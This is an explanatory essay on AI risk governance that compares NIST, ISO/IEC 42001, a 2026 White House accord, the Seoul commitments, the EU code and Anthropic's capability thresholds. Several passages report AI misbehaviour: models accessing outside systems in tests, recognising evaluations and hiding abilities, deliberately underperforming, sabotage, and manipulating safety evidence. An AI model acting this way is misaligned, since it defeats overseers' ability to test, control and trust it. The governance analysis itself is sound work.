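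In the framework, NIST also wrote that where a risk is unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already happening or a catastrophic risk is present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. Because this covers development, a company could not follow it by keeping a dangerous model off the market while continuing to train it. However, NIST expressly declined to prescribe a risk tolerance, so the instruction takes effect only if the organisation itself judges a risk unacceptable.

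In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, a companion document that applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers twelve risks, from confident false statements to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions. A few of these actions depend on capability. The profile suggests that developers prepare a test plan and a response policy before they build highly capable models, so that they can check periodically for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. It also suggests a plan for halting any system whose risk is unacceptable. Of these documents, the profile comes closest to a duty that grows with capability, though the added work is testing and preparation. NIST's draft guidance on misuse goes further in that direction.

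### European standards and NIST's plans

A process standard adopted in Europe may eventually have legal force under the AI Act, but only if the Commission formally cites it. The joint committee of the European standards bodies adopted the text of ISO/IEC 23894 in 2024, according to the foreword to BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024). ISO/IEC 42001 has followed, and iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) contains the Slovenian edition of the European version.

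The committee has been writing its own standards for the Act, including one on quality management (prEN 18286) and one on risk management (prEN 18228), because a management standard built around an organisation's objectives does not guarantee what the Act requires. Under the Act, risk means the risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and a provider must reduce the residual risk of each high-risk system to an acceptable level. The draft on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025, months after the Commission had wanted the whole set finished. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in part because the standards were late.

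Even when complete, these standards will mainly cover uses such as recruitment, credit and medical devices. Makers of frontier models have separate duties under the Act, which are explained in a code of practice.

NIST's direction has changed with the government. President Trump revoked the order behind the generative AI profile in January 2025. That July, the United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. This instruction changes which risks the framework prompts organisations to look for, but it does not tie their effort to how capable their systems are. NIST's newer work is more technical. In February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The initiative covers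 subjects including security and identity.

### An audit when the next model is far more capable

Suppose a developer has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering a chatbot, and the developer's next model can work alone for days and find unknown flaws in software. This is a significant change, so the developer has to repeat its risk and impact assessments, revise its treatment plan, reconsider which controls apply, and ask managers to accept the new residual risk.

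Many companies score a risk by grading its likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two grades. ISO/IEC 42001 permits this method but doesn't require it. For example, a developer that accepts any score up to 8 might use it to score the risk that a user breaks into computer networks with the model's help.

| Model and safeguards | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 2 | 3 | 6 |
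| Next model, same safeguards | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Next model, stronger filters and limited access | 2 | 5 | 10 |

So far the process has worked as its supporters say it should. Nobody forecast the new ability, but the assessment detected it and the developer added safeguards. The score is still 10, though, which is above the developer's limit of 8. The developer could add more protections, offer the model to fewer customers or hold it back. It could also raise the limit to 10.

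The standard allows the developer to raise the limit. An auditor would ask who approved the change, whether it fits the company's AI policy and whether the records are in order. The auditor could report a failure to conform if an engineer had changed the limit without approval, but if senior managers changed it and gave their reasons, no clause allows the auditor to object that 10 is too high. Speeki, a company that sells compliance services, says that the organisation defines its own appetite and tolerance for harm from AI.

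The scoring can understate catastrophic risks. A catastrophe with a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5 scores only 5, well inside the limit. A five-point scale may also give the same top severity grade to an accident that kills a hundred people and one that kills a million. A careful developer would write a special rule for such cases, but the standard doesn't require one.

A more basic problem is that somebody has to think of a risk before anyone can score it. Companies that adopted the standard early told AI Standards Hub that they wanted to treat AI risks like any others, but found them hard to identify because the systems change so fast. If the developer never tests whether its model can find software flaws, the severity score may stay at 3 and the paperwork will show no problem. A process can do without a forecast only if the assessors have good tests for abilities they have not seen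 before, and producing those tests is a research problem.

After a developer is first certified, auditors normally return once a year and repeat the full audit every three years. The developer doesn't need their approval to release a model, so it may release several between visits.

A certificate shows only that the company followed the required process, within the stated scope, in the records and interviews the auditor sampled. Certification does make it less likely that a company has no assessment, or has nobody responsible for acting on one, but the auditor usually will not have tested a model.

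Several frontier developers hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic announced its certificate, issued by Schellman, in January 2025. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have them for parts of their business, and Amazon's first, in 2024, covered four named cloud services. By September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outside companies' systems during tests. These cases don't mean that Anthropic broke the standard, which requires a company to respond to failures and correct their causes. A company can have serious failures and still conform.

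### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six major American AI companies took up the same idea when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general, so the title is misleading to anyone who knows the term's usual meaning.

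The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text, which is about a page long and starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company is to have "four layers of controls and audits", which closely match the steps of ISO/IEC 42001. In December the companies met members of the government's AI task force and agreed dates, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

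| Layer of the Accord | Nearest step in ISO/IEC 42001 | Date agreed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment | Risk treatment | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems | Internal audit and corrective action | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Certification audit | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
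| Independent committee of the board | Management review | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

In some ways, the Accord suits frontier models better than the ISO standard does. Its controls have to cover named dangers, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, both in training and after release. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This requires a result, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 would require only a procedure, and an outsider could tell from a single incident that a company had failed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the wording to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed in the preceding months. The board committee is also a stronger check than a review by managers, who may be the people who want to release the model.

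The Accord is weaker in other respects. The four layers include no capability level at which a company must add safeguards or stop, and no promise of safety research. A company that monitors capabilities learns when its model has become more powerful, but it isn't committed to any particular response.

The Accord also gives the auditor a narrow task, which is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". A filter designed to stop half of dangerous requests is operating as intended if it stops half. In its December statement, the White House described the task more broadly, as hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Monitoring model safety is a different job, and it needs people who can test models. Each company's contract with its auditor will probably determine which job the auditor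 does.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcement, and that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

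Outside opinion was divided. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a step towards self-regulation, though one that left some questions open. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

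### Who sets the bar

The obvious objection is that the company decides how much risk is tolerable and is then assessed against its own limit. The developer in the example above could keep its certificate by raising its limit from 8 to 10. A supporter of the process view can answer that outside auditors and shared minimum standards will make the requirements stricter over time.

Auditors help mostly by encouraging honesty. A company that knows somebody will read its assessment has a reason to write a careful one, and a board that receives an unfavourable report can't easily claim ignorance later. The auditor's independence matters a great deal. ISO's rules for certification firms bar them from certifying a system they recently helped to design, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what auditors of AI management need to know. The Accord has no comparable rules. Desai (2026), in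 *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with very different amounts of scrutiny. She also warns that customers may read a favourable report with a narrow scope as an endorsement of the whole system. Her firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the Accord's text does have the gap she describes.

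Desai's comparison of AI assurance with financial auditing also helps show what AI auditors lack. Accounting rules define profit, and companies do not write those rules themselves, so a financial auditor can say that a company has overstated its profit. An auditor of AI risk has no equivalent definition of tolerable risk. Better auditors cannot supply one, though they can accurately report that a company meets a low standard.

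Shared minimum standards could therefore do more than audits, if they include requirements that a company can fail. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. So far, though, their promise for 31 January 2027 is of "minimum internal standards", which appears to mean that each company writes its own. A common standard could instead set tests that every frontier model must undergo before release and specify a result that rules the release out. That would make it much less like ISO/IEC 42001 and more like a capability threshold.

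Some of the companies have considered a body that could write one. In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry organisation to test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The talks followed a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The authority can fine its members or expel them from the business, and a government agency supervises it.

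## The view that capability thresholds should trigger safeguards

A developer certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can respond to a more dangerous model by raising the level of risk it accepts. Supporters of capability thresholds want developers to decide on their response before a dangerous model exists, by publishing a description of the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it would then need.

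### How a threshold works

To set a threshold, a developer starts with a severe harm, such as a biological attack that kills thousands of people, and works out what currently prevents it. If the main obstacle is a lack of skill, the threshold is a written description of a model's ability to guide an untrained person through the work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company frameworks by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes OpenAI's version. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

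Staff then test the model, for example by giving it laboratory problems or running a trial in which some novices have its help and others don't. They need to draw out everything the model can do, because a model that refuses a request in a test may comply when a determined user rewords it. In this process, which developers call capability elicitation, testers may use versions that haven't been trained to refuse, supply useful tools and allow repeated attempts.

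If the model has reached the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards it had planned for that level. These usually include security for the weights, since anyone who steals them can run the model without any filters. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer holds the model back until they are.

For the most dangerous abilities, safeguards applied only at release may come too late. A model that can break into well-defended systems by itself, for example, could do damage before it is released. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, but one at the Critical level needs them during development, regardless of the company's plans for release.

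### The case for thresholds

Under capability thresholds, a company has to do little beyond regular testing until its models develop dangerous abilities, whereas a rule that one third of R&D spending must go to safety would make it spend the same share from the start. This makes thresholds acceptable to people who disagree about when those abilities will arrive. Someone who thinks they are decades away should expect the commitment to require almost nothing of developers for now, and someone who expects them next year gets a commitment to safeguards.

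The other main argument is about timing. By the time a model is finished, its developer has spent a great deal of money on it and rivals may be about to release their own, so managers have strong reasons to decide that the risk is tolerable. A limit they published two years earlier, without knowing which product it would delay, is more awkward to change. They can still change it, but outsiders can compare the two versions, which they could not do if the limit were in a private risk register.

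A published threshold also gives staff a deadline. Anthropic wrote the first framework of this type in September 2023. Its current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says the earlier ones were a "forcing function" that made several parts of the company finish safety work that commercial priorities would otherwise have pushed aside. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally defined levels of capability, listed the safeguards for each, and promised to pause if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic has since withdrawn that promise. GovAI adds that such frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

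### What companies agreed to in Seoul

The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 promised three outcomes. Most of the substance is in the first, which is that they effectively identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. It has five parts:

1. Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close each model is to them.
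3. Explain how they will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds.
4. Set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, they will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Continually invest in their ability to do the other four.

For the second outcome, accountability, companies are to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to keep these promises. For the third, transparency, they are to publish how they carry out the commitments, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They are also to explain what part outsiders such as governments and academics play in assessing their models.

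The Seoul text defines thresholds as levels of risk, while most companies later wrote thresholds of capability. The two are compatible, because a capability threshold determines when a model needs safeguards and a risk threshold determines whether those safeguards are good enough. Capability is easier to test before release, since risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model and what other tools they have.

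Each company chooses its own thresholds. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and explain its choice with examples of situations that would be intolerable. This requires more public explanation than ISO/IEC 42001 does, but a company could comply with a threshold that others consider much too high.

### The EU code and its test for acceptable risk

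The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate this by other means. The Code's chapter on safety and security covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

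Signatories must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, they define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so signatories have to plan for the next tier before the model reaches it. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far.

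The company then explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and builds a safety margin into that judgment. The margin allows for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that understate what the model can do, and safeguards that users get round. A signatory may proceed with development, sale or use only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for instance by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model, and then repeat the assessment.

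The code sets no figure for acceptable risk, so the company still proposes its own limit. But it has to justify that limit to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models under the Act. The Office can dispute a weak justification, whereas an ISO auditor has no comparable power.

The code is mild on safety research. In its preamble, signatories recognise that the chapter should encourage them to "advance the state of the art", including through precise methods that block dangerous biology without blocking medicine. The code also requires their model evaluations to be at least state of the art, which probably has more practical effect. As researchers develop better tests, the minimum standard rises for every signatory, including those that contributed nothing to the research.

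### Guidance from elsewhere

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups, published *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in October 2023. It sorts models by capability and by how openly they are released, and recommends more extensive precautions for more capable models and more open releases. It advises developers of frontier models to initially favour staged release and restricted access, until they have grounds for confidence in their risk management. This resembles a capability threshold, but the top category covers models that significantly advance on the current state of the art, so the threshold rises as the industry improves. A model could therefore leave the category without becoming any safer.

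NIST applied the idea to deliberate misuse in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a draft it released in July 2024 and revised in January 2025. The draft recommends that developers estimate a planned model's dangerous abilities before they build it, partly from the performance of existing models. It also recommends that they decide in advance how much misuse risk they will accept, protect the weights against theft, and deploy only once they have managed the risk. This goes beyond NIST's general framework, which allows an organisation to leave these judgements until the model exists. The draft does not cover accidents or a model that acts against its operators.

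In China, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It sets two lines for each danger. A model that crosses the "yellow line", an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses the "red line", the developer should suspend deployment, development or both. When the laboratory tested recent Chinese and Western models that month, it found none that had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line in biology and chemistry. This is a problem for the framework because its safeguards depend on knowing whether a model has crossed a line. The Chinese government's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, grades risk by a system's level of intelligence, its setting and the scale of its use.

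### What company frameworks share

In December 2025, METR compared the frameworks of twelve companies, and counted how many contained each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
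| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 |

METR proposed frameworks of this kind in 2023, so it is not a neutral observer. Its count shows only whether an element is present, but it is still informative. Every company promised safeguards, but four did not set conditions for halting development. xAI and the coding firm Magic set thresholds but did not say they intended to draw out a model's full abilities when testing whether it had reached them. Safety research isn't among the nine elements.

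Most companies set thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but the thresholds differ a good deal. For AI research, OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that brings a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's level for acceleration is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Amazon's threshold requires a model to replace human researchers completely. The same model could therefore trigger new duties at one company but not at another.

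Most thresholds are described in words. Microsoft defends this by arguing that understanding of frontier risks is still developing and that qualitative levels leave room for differences between models. xAI preferred a numerical test, under which it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This is easy to check, but it measures how well a safeguard works rather than how capable the model is, and a low rate can make the safeguard look stronger than it is. If each rewording of a question had an independent 5% chance of success, a user who tried twenty times would have about a 64% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

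### Anthropic's thresholds in detail

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version in early December. For each threshold, the company separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own.

| Threshold | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
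|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon: significant help for people with a basic technical background | Keep or improve existing filters, access controls, testing and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons: a substitute for scarce expert skill | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses; advise policymakers on likely threats | The same kind of argument, covering well-resourced attackers |
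| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: models with enough access and autonomy for serious sabotage | Report on abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research: models that replace or dramatically accelerate top research teams | Security research, logging of all critical development work, alignment assessments, outside review | A strong argument covering attackers backed by states, company insiders and the models themselves |

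The two weapons thresholds differ in who receives the help. The lower one concerns someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree. For the higher one, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to design a new weapon. The model crosses the threshold if the team no longer needs the specialist to design one that could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

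Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation at the lower weapons threshold. At the higher one, it recommends that developers be able to withstand much more capable attackers, which would probably require security at about level 4 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND, enough to stop most standard operations by the most capable states. But Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as before, applied more widely. The gap between what it promises and what it thinks safety requires therefore grows with capability. The older design, which gave each level a fixed list of safeguards, was meant to prevent this.

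A model or a trend can meet the automated research threshold. The model would have to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The trend is a doubling in the rate of AI progress, and here Anthropic's arithmetic needs some care. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power, and better algorithms make each unit of it 3 times as useful. Effective computing then grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Progress has doubled if one year brings as much as two normal years, and because growth multiplies, two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold. More generally:

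yearly growth at *s* times the normal pace = 9ˢ

If computing power still grows only 3-fold, algorithms must improve 27-fold for the total to reach 81-fold. Algorithms normally improve 3-fold a year, so the company would need three years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). Doubling researchers' productivity might fall well short of that, and Anthropic warns that the two are different.

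The doubling is relative to both the fastest progress Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research and the progress it would expect without AI's help. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still faster progress if it continues.

### Whether crossing a threshold requires research

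Most frameworks require a developer to add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, but not to do more safety research. Anthropic's automated research threshold is a partial exception. At that threshold, the company plans to fund and complete "moonshot R&D for security", which means ambitious and possibly unconventional projects to protect itself against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to use interpretability in its alignment assessments and to become better at finding ways around its own filters than all the outsiders it pays to look for them.

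Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* described that last goal as "a research problem" on which progress might be hard to predict. The company completed it in October 2026, about three months early, with an automated system that it compared with its public bug bounty programmes. Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April, so the research began well before the company decided that it had reached the threshold. The early start makes sense given how long such work takes, but it also means that crossing the threshold did little to prompt the research. Anthropic has set no budget for the research and calls the roadmap's aims public goals rather than "hard commitments".

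Other documents contain weaker duties of this kind. The fifth Seoul promise is to invest continually in better risk assessment and safeguards. This covers some safety research, but it applies at every level of capability and specifies no amount. OpenAI lists "Research Categories", which are abilities such as deliberately underperforming in tests. It says work on these is needed now because nobody can yet measure them rigorously or because they could undermine other safeguards.

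When a model crosses Anthropic's automated research threshold, the company's clearest new duty is to allow independent review of incomplete risk reports. If a report on the model's risks leaves out information an outside researcher would need, Anthropic must give a nearly complete version to an independent reviewer, who publishes an assessment. The "strong argument" that Anthropic recommends may also require new research, depending on who judges it, which at present is mostly Anthropic.

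### When a threshold comes into view

A threshold that seems clear can be hard to apply. Anthropic added one for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and changed the definition in February, April and July 2026. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI speeds up research considerably but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. That purpose is reasonable, but the change made the threshold harder to cross as the company was getting close to it. Anthropic concedes in the policy's change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

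In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

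The measurements are not that precise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's later estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In Anthropic's example, that range corresponds to between 17-fold and 729-fold growth a year, and the threshold is 81-fold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

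On 10 November Anthropic stated in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, but they leave unclear whether any existing model now counts as one that needs full outside review.

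Anthropic could make the announcement early because its definition lets it count expected progress as well as observed progress. This is sensible because by the time test scores reveal faster progress, the research behind it is over. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers.

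### Tests that miss abilities

A capability threshold works only if the tests detect the capability. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic found that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It had also meant to keep a sixfold buffer, so that a model would trigger safeguards while still well short of the danger level. It could not reliably measure the size of a buffer, and it dropped the figure in October 2024. Anthropic judged that these shortcomings had posed minimal risk, which was probably right for the models of the time.

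More capable models may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may notice tests more often, than the company believes. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

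The main response in the frameworks is to reverse the burden of proof. Since October 2024 Anthropic has looked for a positive case that a model is far from a threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. When it could not make that case, it has sometimes acted as though the model had crossed the threshold. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse without having established that the model needed them. By February 2026 it was finding it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the AI research threshold, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 anyway. The EU code's safety margin works in a similar way. Treating doubt as a reason to add safeguards works well when the safeguards exist and impose little burden, but the burden is much greater when the next step is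 to stop.

### Safeguards that do not exist yet

At the highest capability levels, a developer may have no adequate safeguards to apply. For the automated research threshold, Anthropic recommends controls that even the chief executive could not bypass and protection against theft by the strongest states. It also recommends carefully assembling evidence that a model has no dangerous goals, because AI systems may have produced much of that evidence and could have manipulated it. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind acknowledged that the methods for producing such evidence still needed much work. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which protections will be needed.

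Under most frameworks, a developer is formally supposed to stop if it lacks the necessary safeguards. Meta, for example, promised to stop development if a model reached its critical level and the company could not reduce the risk. This makes the threshold view complete on paper, since a missing safeguard leads to a delay instead of an unprotected release. But the system then depends entirely on companies taking the step that is most expensive for them and that they have the most reason to redefine.

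Anthropic has recently taken part of that step. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. But the dangers of automated research arise largely from models that a company uses internally, and pausing general release does not by itself restrict that use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, Amodei (2026) called for legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help. He still considered a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

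## How the documents weigh progress against risk

Withholding a dangerous model also means losing any benefits it would have brought. Few of the documents state a rule for this trade-off, but their clauses imply four rules. A developer can keep each model's risk under a fixed ceiling, weigh the risk against the benefits, count only the risk that a model adds to what already exists, or withhold the model until someone has shown that it is safe.

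### Four rules and the case for each

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments accepted an upper limit on risk. According to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a library of AI policy documents, they will develop and deploy a model further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". They also promised to use frontier models to help with the world's greatest challenges, but that promise is in a separate passage and doesn't excuse a company for exceeding the limit. The EU code's test of acceptable risk and NIST's advice to cease development when a risk is unacceptable also set upper limits, which the company largely proposes for itself.

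A risk ceiling protects people who never agreed to be put at risk. Most people who would die in an engineered epidemic are not the developer's customers or shareholders, and the model's benefits to others would not compensate them. A ceiling is also harder to manipulate than a weighing of benefits against risks, because a developer that badly wants to release a model can usually find more benefits to count. But a ceiling allows no more risk for a model that might cure a disease than for one that writes advertisements.

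Anthropic's current policy includes the second rule. In each of its regular Risk Reports, the company must explain whether it believes "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits". Doctors similarly accept side effects from a cancer drug that they would not accept from a headache pill. Weighing risks against benefits also takes into account the benefits lost to delay, which a fixed limit on risk does not. In 2026 Anthropic concluded that its models still passed a "societal cost-benefit test", according to a news item on the website of the brokerage Webull. The weakness of this approach is that Anthropic estimates both the risks and the benefits, and earns money if it finds the risks justified.

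Amodei objects to one common version of this rule, which treats AI as a gamble with fixed odds and asks whether the prize is worth the risk. He thinks developers' choices change the odds. If he is right, a developer should compare releasing a model now with releasing it later behind better safeguards, as well as with never releasing it.

The third rule concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists from other models and tools. Anthropic defines a marginal analysis as an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The reasoning is that if an attacker can already use a rival's model to plan the same attack, withholding this one protects hardly anybody and loses its benefits. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did.

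Anthropic attaches conditions to this argument. If it judges that the risk from the whole industry is high, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, must both approve the report. Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), welcomed the August report's coverage of both kinds of risk.

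The strictest version of the fourth rule comes from *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. Under these standards, an AGI "must be mathematically proven to be controllable using formal verification", which means a proof that software meets a written specification. The Institute points out that makers of cars, medicines and sandwiches must give satisfactory evidence of safety before they sell anything. This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows most about the product. It also accepts that a safe model may be delayed, because a developer can still release that model later but cannot undo a catastrophe.

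### One model under all four rules

The rules can give opposite answers about the same model. Suppose a developer sets a ceiling of 0.5 in 10,000 on the yearly chance of a catastrophe, defined here as an event that kills ten million people. If its new model were the only one in the world, it would create a chance of 1 in 10,000. Rivals' models already create a chance of 0.9 in 10,000, and most people who could cause a catastrophe with the new model could also do it with a rival's. Releasing the new model would therefore raise the world's total by only 0.1, to 1 in 10,000. The model exceeds the ceiling if a rule counts its risk in isolation, but not if the rule counts only the risk it adds.

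The model fails the ceiling test because 1.0 is twice the limit. It easily passes a marginal test, even if the developer uses the same figure of 0.5 as the limit on added risk. The tests differ only in whether the developer counts the risk that its model shares with others.

Multiplying each probability by ten million deaths gives 1,000 expected deaths a year from the model on its own and 100 added by its release. In this hypothetical, the model's contribution to medicine saves 500 lives a year, but doctors and researchers using rivals' models would have saved 450 of those people anyway.

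| What the developer counts | Expected deaths a year | Lives saved a year | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's full risk and full benefit | 1,000 | 500 | −500 |
| Only the risk and benefit it adds | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| Only the risk it adds, but its full benefit | 100 | 500 | +400 |

With these figures, the model passes only if the developer leaves out the risks that rivals would have created anyway but keeps the benefits that they would have provided anyway. A more useful model could pass with risks and benefits counted the same way. But the mistake in the last row is easy to make, and Anthropic's conditions for marginal analysis include no instruction to subtract benefits that competitors would supply. They do include an instruction to consider the company's mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. Those may be real benefits, but a company that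 thinks of itself as careful could cite them to justify almost any release.

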